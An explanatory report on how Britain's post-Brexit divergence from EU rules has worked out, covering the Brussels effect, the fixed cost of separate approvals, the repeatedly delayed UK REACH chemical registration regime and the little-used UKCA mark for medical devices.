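# What happens when a smaller jurisdiction departs from a dominant rulebook: Britain after Brexit and the case for national AI safety laws

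## Why small markets find it hard to keep their own rules

Every government sets rules for what firms may sell in its market, from the chemicals in a toy to the tests a heart valve must pass. When a small country writes its own rules alongside those of a much larger market, foreign suppliers have to decide whether the small country's customers are worth a second round of paperwork. The larger market's rulebook is dominant, meaning that firms elsewhere follow it whatever their own governments require.

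Britain is an unusually well-documented case. It followed the rules of the European Union (EU) for nearly fifty years, left the EU in January 2020 and left its single market at the end of that year. The EU still accounted for 45% of British trade in 2025, and more than 91,000 British businesses exported goods there, according to the government's reply to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026). Governments that want their own safety laws for artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice, because the EU and several American states have already legislated.

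### What changed at the end of 2020

Inside the single market, member states share most product rules, and an approval from one country is generally valid in all of them. Theresa May, prime minister from 2016 to 2019, argued that staying in would mean following EU rules without a vote on them. Her successor, Boris Johnson, chose to leave and accepted the new paperwork and border checks that followed. His trade treaty with the EU kept tariffs at zero for goods that count as British or European. But trade economists at the University of Sussex (2021) noted that it had no chapter on mutual recognition of conformity assessment, the testing and certification that shows a product meets the rules. British test bodies could no longer certify goods for the EU.

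British rules hardly changed at first. Much EU law had applied in Britain through a 1972 Act that Parliament was about to repeal, and repeal alone would have left what the Institute for Government calls a "black hole" in the statute book. Parliament therefore copied EU law, almost 7,000 pieces of legislation, into domestic law. According to the official notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, the general aim was to keep the same rules on the day after exit as on the day before and leave any changes to Parliament and the devolved legislatures. So in the early months a British exporter could face a second approval for a product that met identical rules on both sides. This duplication, where two authorities each require the same test or registration, can arise even when their standards do not differ.

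Northern Ireland is the exception because it shares a land border with Ireland, an EU member, and checks along that border would have put the 1998 peace agreement at risk. It therefore still applies more than 350 EU acts, mostly on goods, under an arrangement that the UK and the EU revised in 2023 as the Windsor Framework. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) repeats their promise to protect it. Only Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) is free to set its own goods rules, and whenever it departs from EU rules, it also widens the regulatory gap within the United Kingdom.

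### Two ways for rules to drift apart

Divergence is a growing difference between two sets of rules. It is active when the smaller state changes its own rules, and passive when the larger one changes its rules and the smaller does not follow. Great Britain diverged passively when the EU began requiring one type of charging port on electrical devices and Britain did not adopt the same requirement.

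Passive divergence has been at least as common as active divergence. For January to March 2026, UK in Changing Europe's *UK EU Divergence Tracker Q1 2026* (2026) counted eleven passive cases, nine active ones and eleven in which the two sides moved closer together. A count like this gives a labelling rule the same weight as a major law. The EU's legislative output leaves much scope for passive divergence. Barnard and Reland (2026) report in *Brexit and Regulation* that the European Commission that served from 2019 to 2024 put forward 431 legislative proposals. They add that no British government has systematically tracked passive divergence, so businesses have had to do so themselves.

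Britain has planned far more active divergence from EU rules than it has carried out. Conservative governments started 122 significant plans for it between 2021 and 2024 and delivered very few. The boldest was a 2022 bill under which all the copied EU law would have expired at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to keep it. Businesses objected because they could not tell which rules would apply a year later, and the next government dropped the expiry clause. By May 2026 officials counted 37% of the copied law as "reformed", but Barnard and Reland found that most of these changes either concerned rules that were irrelevant after Brexit, such as those on EU fishing around the Solomon Islands, or were technical rewording.

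### Four courses open to the smaller state

A smaller state can run a full separate regime, with its own rules, regulator and approvals. This gives it complete control, but it has to duplicate work and find the staff to do it. The British civil service grew by 65,000 in the five years after the 2016 referendum, yet Barnard and Reland describe officials as heavily overburdened.

Unilateral recognition, in which a state accepts another's approvals without getting the same in return, is cheaper. Great Britain accepts the EU's CE mark for most manufactured goods. This keeps imports flowing but puts local manufacturers at a disadvantage. *UK-EU Alignment and Divergence* (Barnard, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an EU firm certifies once and sells in both markets, while a British firm needs an EU body's certificate to export. Copying the text of EU rules, which ministers call voluntary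 alignment, does not fix this, because a British product made to EU standards still has to pass an EU body's assessment.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two states accept each other's approvals or test results. Australia and New Zealand do so extensively. Britain asked the EU for one on product testing before their 2025 summit, and the EU refused. Catherine Barnard, a Cambridge professor of EU law, told the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) inquiry that "mutual recognition is not on offer to us", because the EU withholds it from its near neighbours. Consistent with this, the EU accepts American and Australian tests on batches of medicine but not British ones, and in early 2026 its governments authorised talks on a recognition agreement with South Korea. Switzerland does have mutual recognition of product tests, but as part of a package that includes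 free movement of people and payments to the EU.

The remaining option is dynamic alignment, a commitment to keep domestic rules matched to another jurisdiction's rules as they change, in return for the removal of most checks and paperwork. Barnard told the committee that such arrangements vary in strictness. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt new EU laws case by case. Switzerland may refuse a law and accept compensatory measures. For Northern Ireland, adoption is almost automatic. Under the Gibraltar agreement, failure to keep up can end the whole deal within three months. David Collins, a trade law professor who gave evidence beside her, would use the term only for the strictest version. In November 2026, Britain and the EU settled treaties with dynamic alignment on food standards and carbon trading (Peers, 2026, *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*), and the government has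 published a European Partnership Bill to carry them out.

### The Brussels effect

Firms often follow the larger market's rules before their own government has chosen any of these courses. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In its de facto form, companies adopt EU rules across their worldwide business because one version is cheaper than several. British carmakers, for instance, still build to updated EU safety and emissions rules that British law does not impose. In its de jure form, other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. The de facto form often helps bring about the de jure form, because exporters who have already paid to comply want the same rules imposed on domestic rivals who have not.

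In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford argued that a jurisdiction needs more than a big market to have this influence. Its market must first be large relative to a firm's sales elsewhere. When the EU restricted heavy metals in cars, Japanese and Korean manufacturers with many European customers adjusted, while American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, largely ignored the rule. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff and the legal power to shut out firms that do not comply. Finally, it must want strict rules, because a product built to a strict standard can usually be sold under a lax one as well.

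Her other two conditions concern what is being regulated. First, it must be unable to move away. Consumers stay where they are, so a firm either meets the local rules or gives up those customers, whereas a tax on share trading can push the trading to another city. Second, the product must be what Bradford calls non-divisible, meaning that making two versions is impossible or not worth the money. This may be because the firm would lose economies of scale, because two global companies cannot legally merge in one country and stay separate in another, or because it is technically difficult to handle European data separately from the rest.

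A smaller state that loosens a rule may therefore change little for exporters, who go on meeting the strict one. If it tightens a rule beyond the dominant rulebook, some firms may stop supplying it, because its market is too small to make them put up with the stricter rule. The theory also fits finance, the main sector in which Britain has deliberately gone its own way. Finance is mobile, and London, with 38% of the world's foreign exchange trading, is large enough to compete. Britain also had less EU access left to protect. The EU has formally accepted British financial rules as equivalent in only two areas, while Britain has made 21 such decisions for the EU.

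Bradford argues from cases, so her conditions are better at predicting where the effect will occur than how strong it will be. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she names Brexit, the EU's shrinking share of the world economy, and geo-blocking (cutting off users by location) as things that could weaken it. Geo-blocking makes it cheaper to offer separate versions in different markets, which matters directly for online services and AI models.

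### A worked illustration of the fixed cost

The Brussels effect explains why firms meet the larger market's standard, but not why a product that already meets it can still disappear from the smaller market. The cost of approval alone is enough to explain that.

A separate approval costs a firm money for test fees, documents and perhaps a local representative. This cost is the same whether the firm goes on to sell a hundred units or a million. To recover it within a year, the firm's yearly sales in the small market must at least equal the approval cost divided by its profit margin before that cost. For example, using invented figures, a firm with a 10% margin and an approval cost of £150,000 would need £1.5m of sales.

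| Yearly sales in the small market | Profit if the larger market's approval counts | Profit after a separate approval | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m | £2m | £1.85m | Stays |
| £2m | £200,000 | £50,000 | Stays, with a thin reward |
| £0.2m | £20,000 | a loss of £130,000 | Withdraws |

The product that sells £0.2m a year disappears. To break even in the first year, the firm would have to raise its price by 65% without losing any customers. Even if the approval never expired, the firm would need seven and a half years of sales to recover F. In a neighbouring market ten times as large, the same product might sell £2m a year and make a profit after F. The product that already sells £2m a year in the smaller market is also at some risk, because a firm with limited staff may put off an application that earns it only £50,000.

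Under unilateral recognition, F falls to zero for any firm that already holds the larger market's approval, and the small product returns to the small market. A firm based in the small market must still pay for the larger market's approval to export there, unless mutual recognition or an equivalent treaty removes that cost. The calculation also leaves out any benefit buyers get for their £150,000, such as the domestic regulator catching faults that the larger one misses.

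Something similar happened in Northern Ireland, with a far smaller F. Since late 2024 the EU has required firms that sell consumer products there or in the EU to have a contact point based in the EU. Barnard and Reland put the cost at €150 per product per year. At a 10% margin, a product needs €1,500 of yearly sales to cover that, but some businesses in Great Britain stopped supplying Northern Ireland. Many of them were presumably small sellers with long lists of slow-moving products. These losses look trivial in trade statistics, but a customer who needs a particular spare part may have no substitute.

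### The case for separate rules

Divergence can still make sense, because a government acting alone can move faster than 27 member states that must first agree. England loosened its rules on gene-edited crops while the EU was working on its own reform, although the food treaty may bring in the EU's version anyway.

A national rule can also fit local conditions. Barnard and Reland argue, however, that a "tailored" trade rule is close to a contradiction, because the purpose of a product standard is that many countries share it. Their objection is strong for goods that cross borders but much weaker for things that do not. For example, protecting sand eels in British waters or natural soundscapes in Wales costs a machinery exporter nothing.

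Separate national rules also allow experiment. When every country follows one rulebook, a bad rule applies everywhere and nobody can compare it with an alternative. The Leave campaign made this argument in 2016 under the name "regulatory diversity", though the campaign briefing that Barnard and Reland examined named only one EU law to scrap, on clinical trials. Britain eventually replaced its clinical trial rules. Since April 2026 researchers there have had one combined review of the ethics and the science, which other countries can compare with their own systems.

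Collins also argues that border friction affects firms that trade with the EU, whereas alignment puts EU rules on every firm in the sector, including those that never export. He told the Lords committee that the damage alignment does to growth inside Britain far outweighs the gain at the border, but he gave no estimate in that session. The record since 2021 is some evidence against his view. Ministers who shared it had years to remove such rules and removed few, partly because British voters showed little interest in weaker protections.

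The democratic argument against dynamic alignment, which does not depend on any estimate, is that a parliament takes on laws it did not write. British MPs could approve or reject each measure but not amend it. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee heard that the food agreement alone might bring at least 780 pieces of EU law a year within its scope. Jonathan Faull replies in IEP Bocconi's *Dynamic Alignment with the EU* that such a country can shape rules before the EU decides them. Britain would do this through early consultation but would not have a vote.

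## Chemicals: registering 20,000 substances a second time

For industrial chemicals, Britain set up a full separate regime, the most expensive option open to a smaller state. It had been one of the driving forces behind the EU's 2007 regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH), according to Green Alliance's *What has happened to British chemicals regulation since Brexit?* (2025). Since January 2021 Great Britain has run its own version, UK REACH, which began as a copy with minor changes. Nearly six years later, companies still do not have to meet its central requirement.

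### How REACH works

REACH makes companies responsible for showing that they understand the chemicals they sell. A firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it by sending the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on its hazards and uses, under the principle of "no data, no market". Officials do not have to approve the substance before it goes on sale, but registration is meant to give them the information they need to intervene later.

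The dossier must contain more information at higher tonnages. From ten tonnes a year, a firm must also write a chemical safety report, and if the substance is hazardous, the report has to explain how people and wildlife might be exposed to it and how to limit the risk. Most of the cost comes from laboratory studies, some of them on animals. Firms that sell the same substance therefore form a group, share their studies, agree on what the results mean and submit the data jointly. The studies still belong to whoever paid for them, so a newcomer has to buy access.

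In evaluation, officials check a share of the dossiers, review plans for new tests and can demand more information on a substance that worries them. Authorisation deals with the worst substances, such as those that cause cancer. Officials first put these on a "candidate list" of substances of very high concern. If they later move a substance to the authorisation list, a firm needs specific permission to keep using it. A restriction bans or limits a substance for everybody and can cover a whole category, as the EU's restriction on microplastics does.

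A companion law on classification, labelling and packaging, known as CLP, sets the hazard classes, such as "causes cancer", and the warning label for each.

### Why British firms had to register again

When Britain left, companies had already registered about 20,000 of the substances on the British market with ECHA. The *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which is in charge of the policy, explains that the data did not pass to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE, the workplace safety regulator that now runs UK REACH, could read what ECHA publishes but did not have the full dossiers. The copied law still barred any substance without a dossier from the market, so all 20,000 needed a new one.

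The new duty also applied to firms that had never registered anything. Before Brexit, a paint maker in Leeds could buy pigment from a German supplier and rely on the supplier's registration. Afterwards it was an importer and had to register. To get the data, it would have to negotiate with a consortium of EU companies, which had no obvious reason to offer a low price. The law firm Burges Salmon describes buying data rights as one of the main costs of replicating REACH.

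The money would have bought almost no new knowledge. Defra accepted that British dossiers could not be expected to contain different conclusions about a substance's hazards, because most would rest on the same studies as the EU ones.

Supplies continued because the government let firms that already bought from the EU keep doing so if they notified HSE, with the full dossier due later. That could not help British exporters, who also need an EU registration. Recyclers may be the worst affected. An EU firm that recovers a chemical from waste can rely on the original registration if the chemical's structure has not changed, but a British recycler has to register the same chemical again before selling it in the EU. In Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), Andrew Cooper, a Labour MP, raised the case of Indaver, a recycling company with a site in his constituency,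 and the minister, Emma Hardy, agreed with him. Britain cannot fix this alone because it is an EU rule.

### Where the £2bn estimate comes from

The £2bn that industry would have to spend on registering existing substances again has been central to British policy since 2021. Defra's impact assessment, *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), explains the calculation. Officials took the notifications that firms had sent to HSE during the changeover and counted each substance once, at the highest tonnage any firm had reported, which gave 21,000 substances. They multiplied that by an average of £103,000 for a full dossier to get £2.17bn. Their 2023 estimate was £2.0bn, and the increase came mainly from adding late notifications.

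Both inputs are rough. The cost per substance comes from an unpublished consultants' study. The number of substances comes from notifications, which many firms sent without necessarily intending to register, since a supplier might do it for them or they might drop the product. Defra's range was therefore wide, from £1.3bn to £3.5bn, and the 2026 document narrows it only slightly, lowering the top to £3.3bn. For the low figure, officials left out substances with no reported tonnage. For the high figure, they applied the cost to each registration instead of each substance, so it is roughly what industry would pay if British firms selling the same chemical failed to share their data.

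The £2bn is also a forecast, and firms have not spent most of it because ministers have postponed every deadline before it arrived. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the government's cost estimates, suggested that Defra look into how much firms have already spent preparing for those deadlines.

For a single product, the average cost matters more than the total. At a 10% margin, a firm that paid the £103,000 alone would need just over £1m of British sales to cover it. A solvent sold by the tanker would easily reach that, but a speciality additive might not. Defra feared that companies would leave some substances unregistered and that supply chains would suffer. The closest evidence on how firms react is a 2015 European Commission survey about the original EU registrations, cited in the impact assessment. Between 69% and 78% of firms absorbed the cost, about a fifth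 raised prices and 13% altered production. British firms, with a smaller market, would probably have reacted more sharply.

### Four sets of deadlines

The timetable, which Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) traces from the start, has now changed three times.

| Year of decision | Deadlines for full registration (all in October) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
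| 2019 | 2021 | Original plan, one date for all substances |
| 2020 | 2023, 2025 and 2027 | Phasing by tonnage and hazard |
| 2023 | 2026, 2028 and 2030 | Cost of EU data; time to design a cheaper model |
| 2026 | 2029, 2030 and 2031 | Cheaper model not ready |

The most dangerous substances and those in the largest quantities have the earliest deadlines. *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) set the current dates and came into force on 6 August, less than twelve weeks before the deadline they replaced. HSE must also check a fifth of the dossiers and now has until October 2036 to do so, almost sixteen years after the regime began.

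The latest delay was partly political. The government elected in 2024 wanted closer relations with the EU and paused the work while it reconsidered chemicals policy. Industry wanted even more time. Of the 210 organisations and firms that answered Defra's consultation, 70% ranked a timetable running to 2033 first. Environmental groups preferred one that ended in April 2031. Defra chose one-year gaps between deadlines, reasoning that the old two-year gaps were meant to give firms time to negotiate for EU data, which most would no longer need.

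Small firms gained least, because small quantities fall under the last deadline, which moved by only a year. Robbie Moore, the Conservative spokesman, told the Commons that, according to the impact assessment, 98% of the 3,195 registered businesses in the sector are micro, small or medium-sized.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Extension of the UK REACH Submission Deadlines* (2026) puts the benefit of the delay at £83m, most of which is the value of paying costs later. The figure leaves out a larger gain that Defra did not try to estimate, which firms get from not preparing dossiers under rules that are about to change. The committee also said Defra could consider how likely a further extension was.

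### The redesign of March 2026

Defra published its cheaper system, the alternative transitional registration model (ATRm), on 30 March 2026. It covers only substances that already had an EU registration when Britain left. Firms will still have to register these substances, but they will submit "hazard conclusions" instead of the underlying evidence. A conclusion might be that a substance burns skin, or that it does no harm below a certain exposure. ECHA publishes many of these conclusions. Firms that sell the same substance will form British groups, like the EU ones, to agree on the conclusions and share any costs.

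If HSE needs the evidence behind a conclusion, it will have a new power to demand it from the companies concerned. The 2024 assessment assumed that HSE would use this power on about 21 substances a year and ask for the full set of studies on only about two. On those assumptions, the power would cost industry £0.4m a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of collecting everything in advance.

Three-quarters of respondents to the 2024 consultation agreed that dropping the detailed hazard data would not compromise protection. Nearly 90% of large and medium-sized businesses agreed, while 55% of non-governmental organisations disagreed.

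Defra then dropped a part of its plan that it had called "crucial for sustaining robust safeguards". Its analysts had found that EU dossiers often contain too little information about how people use a chemical and come into contact with it. The 2024 proposal would have made firms provide better information on this for Great Britain, to make up for the missing hazard data. It was the main way in which British registration might have produced knowledge that the EU did not already have. Defra put the one-off cost at £22m, about 1% of the original bill, though this figure was based on a consultants' guess at the staff time needed. Businesses replied that importers could not easily get such details from customers further down the supply chain, some of whom regard them as trade secrets. Among all respondents, 42% doubted that the requirement would achieve its aims and 20% thought it would. By March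 2026 Defra considered it unnecessary, because Britain would now take its regulatory decisions largely from the EU.

Defra's change of policy matters more than the paperwork. The department now intends to start from the decisions of other trusted jurisdictions, "especially the EU", and to match EU decisions on chemicals unless there are compelling reasons to diverge. Hardy told MPs that the reform should be in place by December 2028.

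### What industry still expects to pay

The chemical industry's trade bodies were not satisfied. The Alliance of Chemical Associations estimates that duplicate registration will still cost more than £500m, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill*. The Chemical Business Association welcomed the progress but also expects costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm*.

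The government's figures give the same amount. Its model would cut the £2.17bn cost by 71%, leaving about £630m. The average dossier for a substance would cost about £28,000 instead of £103,000, a saving of £75,000. The two sides therefore broadly agree on the size of the remaining bill but disagree about whether anyone should have to pay it.

The alliance wants Britain to accept EU registrations unilaterally and ask firms only to notify HSE of what they sell. Industry made a similar proposal in 2021, under which HSE would have looked up public data and asked firms for the rest. Defra examined the idea with a working group and rejected it. Officials objected that it would move responsibility for safety from companies to the regulator and give importers from the EU permanently lighter duties than British manufacturers.

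The first objection has weakened since 2024. If Britain normally follows EU decisions, HSE has less need for a separate file on each substance, and a notification would tell it who sells what. The second objection still applies, because a British manufacturer without an EU registration would have to produce a dossier while its German competitor sent only a notification. But many British manufacturers that export to the EU hold EU registrations anyway, and the rest could have kept a lighter British route.

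Companies do not yet know whether they may legally copy hazard conclusions from ECHA's website without permission from the owner of the underlying study. If they may not, some will have to negotiate with the consortia after all, which could reduce the savings. The adhesives and sealants trade body BASA welcomed the later deadlines but still calls the model unworkable in its current form, according to Chemical Industry Journal's *BASA welcomes delayed REACH deadlines*.

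The redesign does not help with substances that companies first registered in the EU after 2020. British law treats these as new, so companies must submit the full data in both Britain and the EU. Defra expects only about 40 new registrations a year, so the total cost is small compared with the £2bn. But the duplication is permanent, it affects the newest products, and the alliance says it can include animal tests. A company with a novel coating might reasonably launch it in the EU first and in Britain later.

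### Can Britain diverge without the data?

Environmental groups have the opposite objection to the redesign. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of these groups, told a House of Lords committee in its *Submission on the draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* that repeated delays had prolonged people's exposure to harmful chemicals. Defra replied that safety data sheets, labels and workplace rules still applied, and that HSE could restrict a substance in the meantime.

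The coalition's more serious objection concerns the right to diverge. If HSE holds only the EU's conclusions, it is hard to see how it could reach different ones on scientific grounds. It could demand the underlying studies, but then firms would face the costs and delays that the redesign is supposed to remove. Defra answered that HSE classifies hazards through a separate process, which draws on a broad range of evidence and does not depend on companies' registrations. That is true, but Defra did not explain where HSE would find a full set of studies when the best one belongs to an EU consortium.

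So the cheaper model works well only as long as Britain rarely departs from EU decisions. Defra's example of a compelling reason to depart is the need to protect essential national infrastructure. Officials at a trade show in May 2026 spoke of "very exceptional circumstances", which Baker (2026), in *UK to prioritise alignment with EU on chemicals regulation*, understood to include national security. HSE gave the Lords a much longer list of reasons for its decisions on hazard classification, including disagreement with ECHA's methods and broad economic or industrial considerations. The coalition fears that such a list would let a British manufacturer lobby to keep a harmful product on sale. The criteria are still unsettled, and Defra has promised to consult on them.

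The legal text of the redesign is also unfinished. Defra opened a technical consultation on it in the autumn, with a closing date of 10 November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*). In the July Lords debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*, a peer who had been a member of the European Parliament when it considered the original REACH asked, "What is the endgame?" after noting that legislation and guidance were due in 2027.

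### What each side has restricted since 2021

The EU continued to restrict chemicals while Britain worked on registration. CHEM Trust, a campaign group, counted 13 new EU restrictions against one in Great Britain between the start of 2021 and late 2025. The EU's restrictions covered microplastics that manufacturers add to products, lead in PVC and cancer-causing compounds in artificial football pitches. Over a similar period, the EU added 42 substances to its list of very high concern and Britain added none, according to Green Alliance.

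This is passive divergence. Defra calls it unintended and puts it down to UK REACH working much more slowly than the EU's system.

The British restriction on lead in ammunition took four and a half years and more than £1m of public money. The EU is also slow. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the formal evaluation of a proposed EU ban at almost five and a half years, though that proposal covers a very large group of PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals" found in non-stick and waterproof products. An EU review of the active ingredients in disinfectants and other biocides began in 2001 with a target of 2011, and by 2026 it was about half finished. But the EU has the staff and data to work on many substances at once, so a country with a much smaller regulator can match its speed on a single decision and still fall further behind every year.

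People's exposure to chemicals differs less between Britain and the EU than the law does, because the Brussels effect brings many products up to the EU rule anyway. The people most likely to be affected are those who buy goods made only for the British market, or goods that can no longer be sold in the EU. Green Alliance warns that such goods could be dumped in Britain, but gives no measurements.

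The government has begun to close the gap by copying EU listings. In February 2026 Defra announced that it would review every substance the EU had added to its "very high concern" list since 2021 and add it to the British list where appropriate. Chemical Industry Journal's *UK REACH* reports that later EU additions will go through the same review. Marc Casale, a Defra official, said at the May trade show that alignment would avoid "time-consuming, costly and unnecessary duplication of EU assessments".

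### New hazard classes, by way of Northern Ireland

Labelling followed a similar path, with added pressure from Belfast. The EU has added hazard classes to its classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) law, including ones for chemicals that disrupt hormones and for toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and move easily through water. HSE decided that Great Britain would not adopt these unless they became part of the international labelling system.

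A substance's hazard class can have large effects beyond its label because other laws refer to it. In the EU, classifying a substance as a known or suspected hormone disruptor now automatically bans it from toys and food packaging. Green Alliance reports an estimate that 19 pieces of British legislation depend on hazard classification. A country that lacks a class must write some other trigger if it wants to copy a ban that relies on that class.

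The new classes do apply in Northern Ireland, so the same drum of chemicals could need different labels in Belfast and Liverpool. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly tried to block the change through the Stormont Brake, a procedure that lets them ask the British government to stop a new EU rule from applying there. The government refused in January 2025 but promised to consult on one regime for the whole United Kingdom. UK in Changing Europe's *Divergence Tracker* (2025) suggested that copying EU rules across the UK could become a regular way to avoid a regulatory split between Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

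Progress has been slow. HSE asked for initial views in summer 2025 and surveyed firms about costs in spring 2026. On 26 October 2026 Sir Stephen Timms, the minister responsible, confirmed that HSE intends to adopt six new EU hazard classes and the EU's new labelling requirements (UK Parliament, *Chemicals*, 2026). On 10 November he told Parliament that ministers may hold another, narrower consultation first, with legislation to follow in 2027.

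One reason for the delay is that the Retained EU Law Act, which began as the 2022 bill to let copied EU law expire, made it easier for Britain to loosen its copy of EU law than to keep it up to date. HSE used the Act's powers to make other changes to the labelling rules in 2026, but those powers cannot increase the burden on business. New hazard classes do, so they need separate legislation.

### What the separate regime has produced

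The lead restriction is the clearest gain. Lead shot and bullets poison thousands of waterbirds and other animals every year, and the restriction, which covers both, became law on 1 April 2026. It will end the use of lead shot at outdoor shooting ranges from April 2029, with an exemption for Olympic-level athletes (UK government, *UK REACH restriction on lead in ammunition*, 2026). An EU proposal of February 2026 was still a draft and dealt only with gunshot (European Commission, *Commission Regulation amending Annex XVII to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2026). Here Britain, acting alone, went further than the EU. This was easier because most of the people affected shoot in Britain, so the rule had little effect on exports.

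Some companies have probably gained where Britain has been less strict than the EU. Britain has generally been more lenient towards industrial users of substances on the authorisation list, and it took a less protective approach to chemicals in tattoo inks. A firm that sells only in Britain may have avoided the cost of reformulating its products. It is unclear whether the country as a whole has benefited, because nobody has compared those savings with the harm. Defra said in its 2024 assessment that the effects of restrictions vary too much from case to case to give an average.

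Other possible benefits have not arrived. The 2024 plan would have required HSE's approval before any test on vertebrate animals. Current rules require this only for substances in larger quantities. Defra has since made the 2024 proposal part of its wider reforms. A complete British register of who sells which chemicals will not exist until 2031 at the earliest.

The Regulatory Policy Committee asked Defra why Britain needs a new system of its own if HSE can rely on EU data while the deadlines move. One reason is that registration gives HSE a company in Great Britain that it can legally hold responsible and order to produce evidence. Another is that a separate system lets Britain depart from EU rules when something important is at stake, though the value of that option depends on whether HSE has the evidence to use it.

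PFAS will probably be the first big test. ECHA's committee on economic effects adopted its final opinion on the proposed broad ban on 19 November 2026, completing the scientific stage. In May, Hardy called these chemicals one of the most pressing environmental challenges but said that the government did not see regulation as the only answer. If the EU adopts the ban, her department will have to follow it or give a compelling reason not to.

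## Medical devices and product marks: a British mark that few manufacturers used

Britain launched its own approval mark for medical devices in January 2021, as part of a plan to replace the EU's CE mark on goods from toys to lifts. Five years later, about 90% of the devices on the market in Great Britain still carried the CE mark. Device makers had been waiting for the British mark to become compulsory, much as chemical companies are still waiting for a registration duty that ministers keep postponing. In October 2026 the government told most device makers that they would never have to use the British mark.

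### Who tests a device

Medical devices range from bandages and wheelchairs to pacemakers and software that helps doctors make diagnoses. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates them, and its consultation document *Medical devices regulations* (2026) sorts general devices into four classes by risk. Spectacle frames are in class I, hearing aids in class IIa, ventilators in class IIb, and pacemakers and artificial hips in class III. Blood tests and other products that examine samples outside the body, known as in vitro diagnostics, have their own classes.

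Most medical devices go on sale in the EU without approval from a government agency. The maker of a simple class I product declares that the product meets the rules. For anything riskier, the maker hires a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a member state, which examines the technical file and the factory's quality system, issues a certificate and returns for audits. In either case, the maker puts the CE mark on the product as its own claim to have met EU rules, and can then sell it throughout the EU.

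British notified bodies certified medical devices for the whole EU until Britain left the single market. The MHRA now designates "approved bodies", which certify devices for Great Britain only. A device that passes gets the UK Conformity Assessed (UKCA) mark.

Approved bodies check devices against British regulations from 2002, which are based on earlier EU directives. In May 2021 the EU replaced its main directives with the stricter Medical Device Regulation (EU MDR), and a year later it did the same for in vitro diagnostics (EU IVDR). Great Britain kept the old rules, so within five months of its launch the UKCA mark certified devices against standards that the EU was abandoning. This passive divergence extends to some products sold on the high street, such as dermal fillers and coloured contact lenses with no medical purpose, which now come under the EU's device rules but not Britain's.

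### How the deadlines moved

The original plan gave manufacturers a short grace period to switch marks. Ministers extended it twice for ordinary goods. In August 2023 the business department abolished the deadline for 18 sets of product rules, including those for toys, machinery and electrical equipment.

Medical devices were not on that list. The health department was planning a new device law, and Cooley's *UK government provides limited extensions to recognition of CE marks* (2023) explains that the department extended recognition only until the new regime arrived, which it expected in July 2025.

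| Decision | CE mark on ordinary goods | CE mark on medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Accepted until the end of 2021 | Accepted until June 2023 |
| 2021 | Until the end of 2022 | No change |
| 2022 | Until the end of 2024 | No change |
| 2023 | No end date | Until June 2028 or June 2030 |
| 2026 | No change | No end date for devices that meet current EU rules, once Parliament agrees |

General medical devices with CE marks lose access to the Great Britain market on one of two dates, depending on whether they hold certificates under the old EU directives or the new regulations. Under the MHRA's guidance, *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026), access ends in June 2028 for those with the older certificates and in June 2030 for those with the newer ones.

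Britain's 2023 extension was partly a response to a backlog of approvals in the EU. The EU's new regulation required notified bodies to reassess thousands of existing products, and in March 2023 the EU gave them and the manufacturers more time so that hospitals would not run short. Britain relied on EU approvals, so the backlog affected it too, and it extended its own dates two months later.

The new British law is not yet in force. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. Trotter and Read, in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, expect the part on market access to take effect about six months after ministers sign the final version. Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* points out that the draft closely follows the EU MDR in substance, so Britain will have taken more than five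 years to produce a separate regime that resembles the one it declined to adopt in 2021.

### Why manufacturers did not switch

A manufacturer with a CE certificate had little reason to get a British (UKCA) one. The CE mark was enough to sell in Great Britain, at least until the next deadline, and firms that exported to the EU needed it anyway because the EU accepted no other mark. The rules behind the UKCA mark were also due for replacement, so a firm that certified early risked having to do it again.

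Northern Ireland gave some firms a further reason to use the CE mark. The region applies the EU device regulations under the Windsor Framework, so a device with only a UKCA certificate cannot be sold there. This matters most for companion diagnostics, tests that show whether a patient is likely to benefit from a particular drug. Drug licences cover the whole United Kingdom, so the matching test has to be legal in Northern Ireland as well as Great Britain, which in practice means it needs a CE mark.

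Even firms that wanted the British mark might have struggled to find a body to test their devices. When the government set the 2025 date for the new regime, it said in *Medical devices*, a notice to industry, that it had taken account of concerns about the limited capacity of testing bodies. Great Britain had four approved bodies for devices at the start of 2023. The MHRA added three that August, but seven bodies could not have quickly reassessed nine-tenths of the market.

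Another reason, according to the MHRA, is that most manufacturers put off the UKCA mark while the agency spent 2023 to 2025 designing a lighter British check for devices that already had a CE certificate. But Bristows' *Recognition of CE-marked medical devices in the UK* reports that a few companies sent their CE-marked devices to a British approved body in November 2024, when the MHRA published its proposals. Eight months later the government signalled that such a review would probably not be necessary.

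Each postponement therefore left the firms that had prepared worse off than those that had done nothing. After two or three postponements, a sensible manufacturer would doubt the next deadline too. The same probably happened with chemicals.

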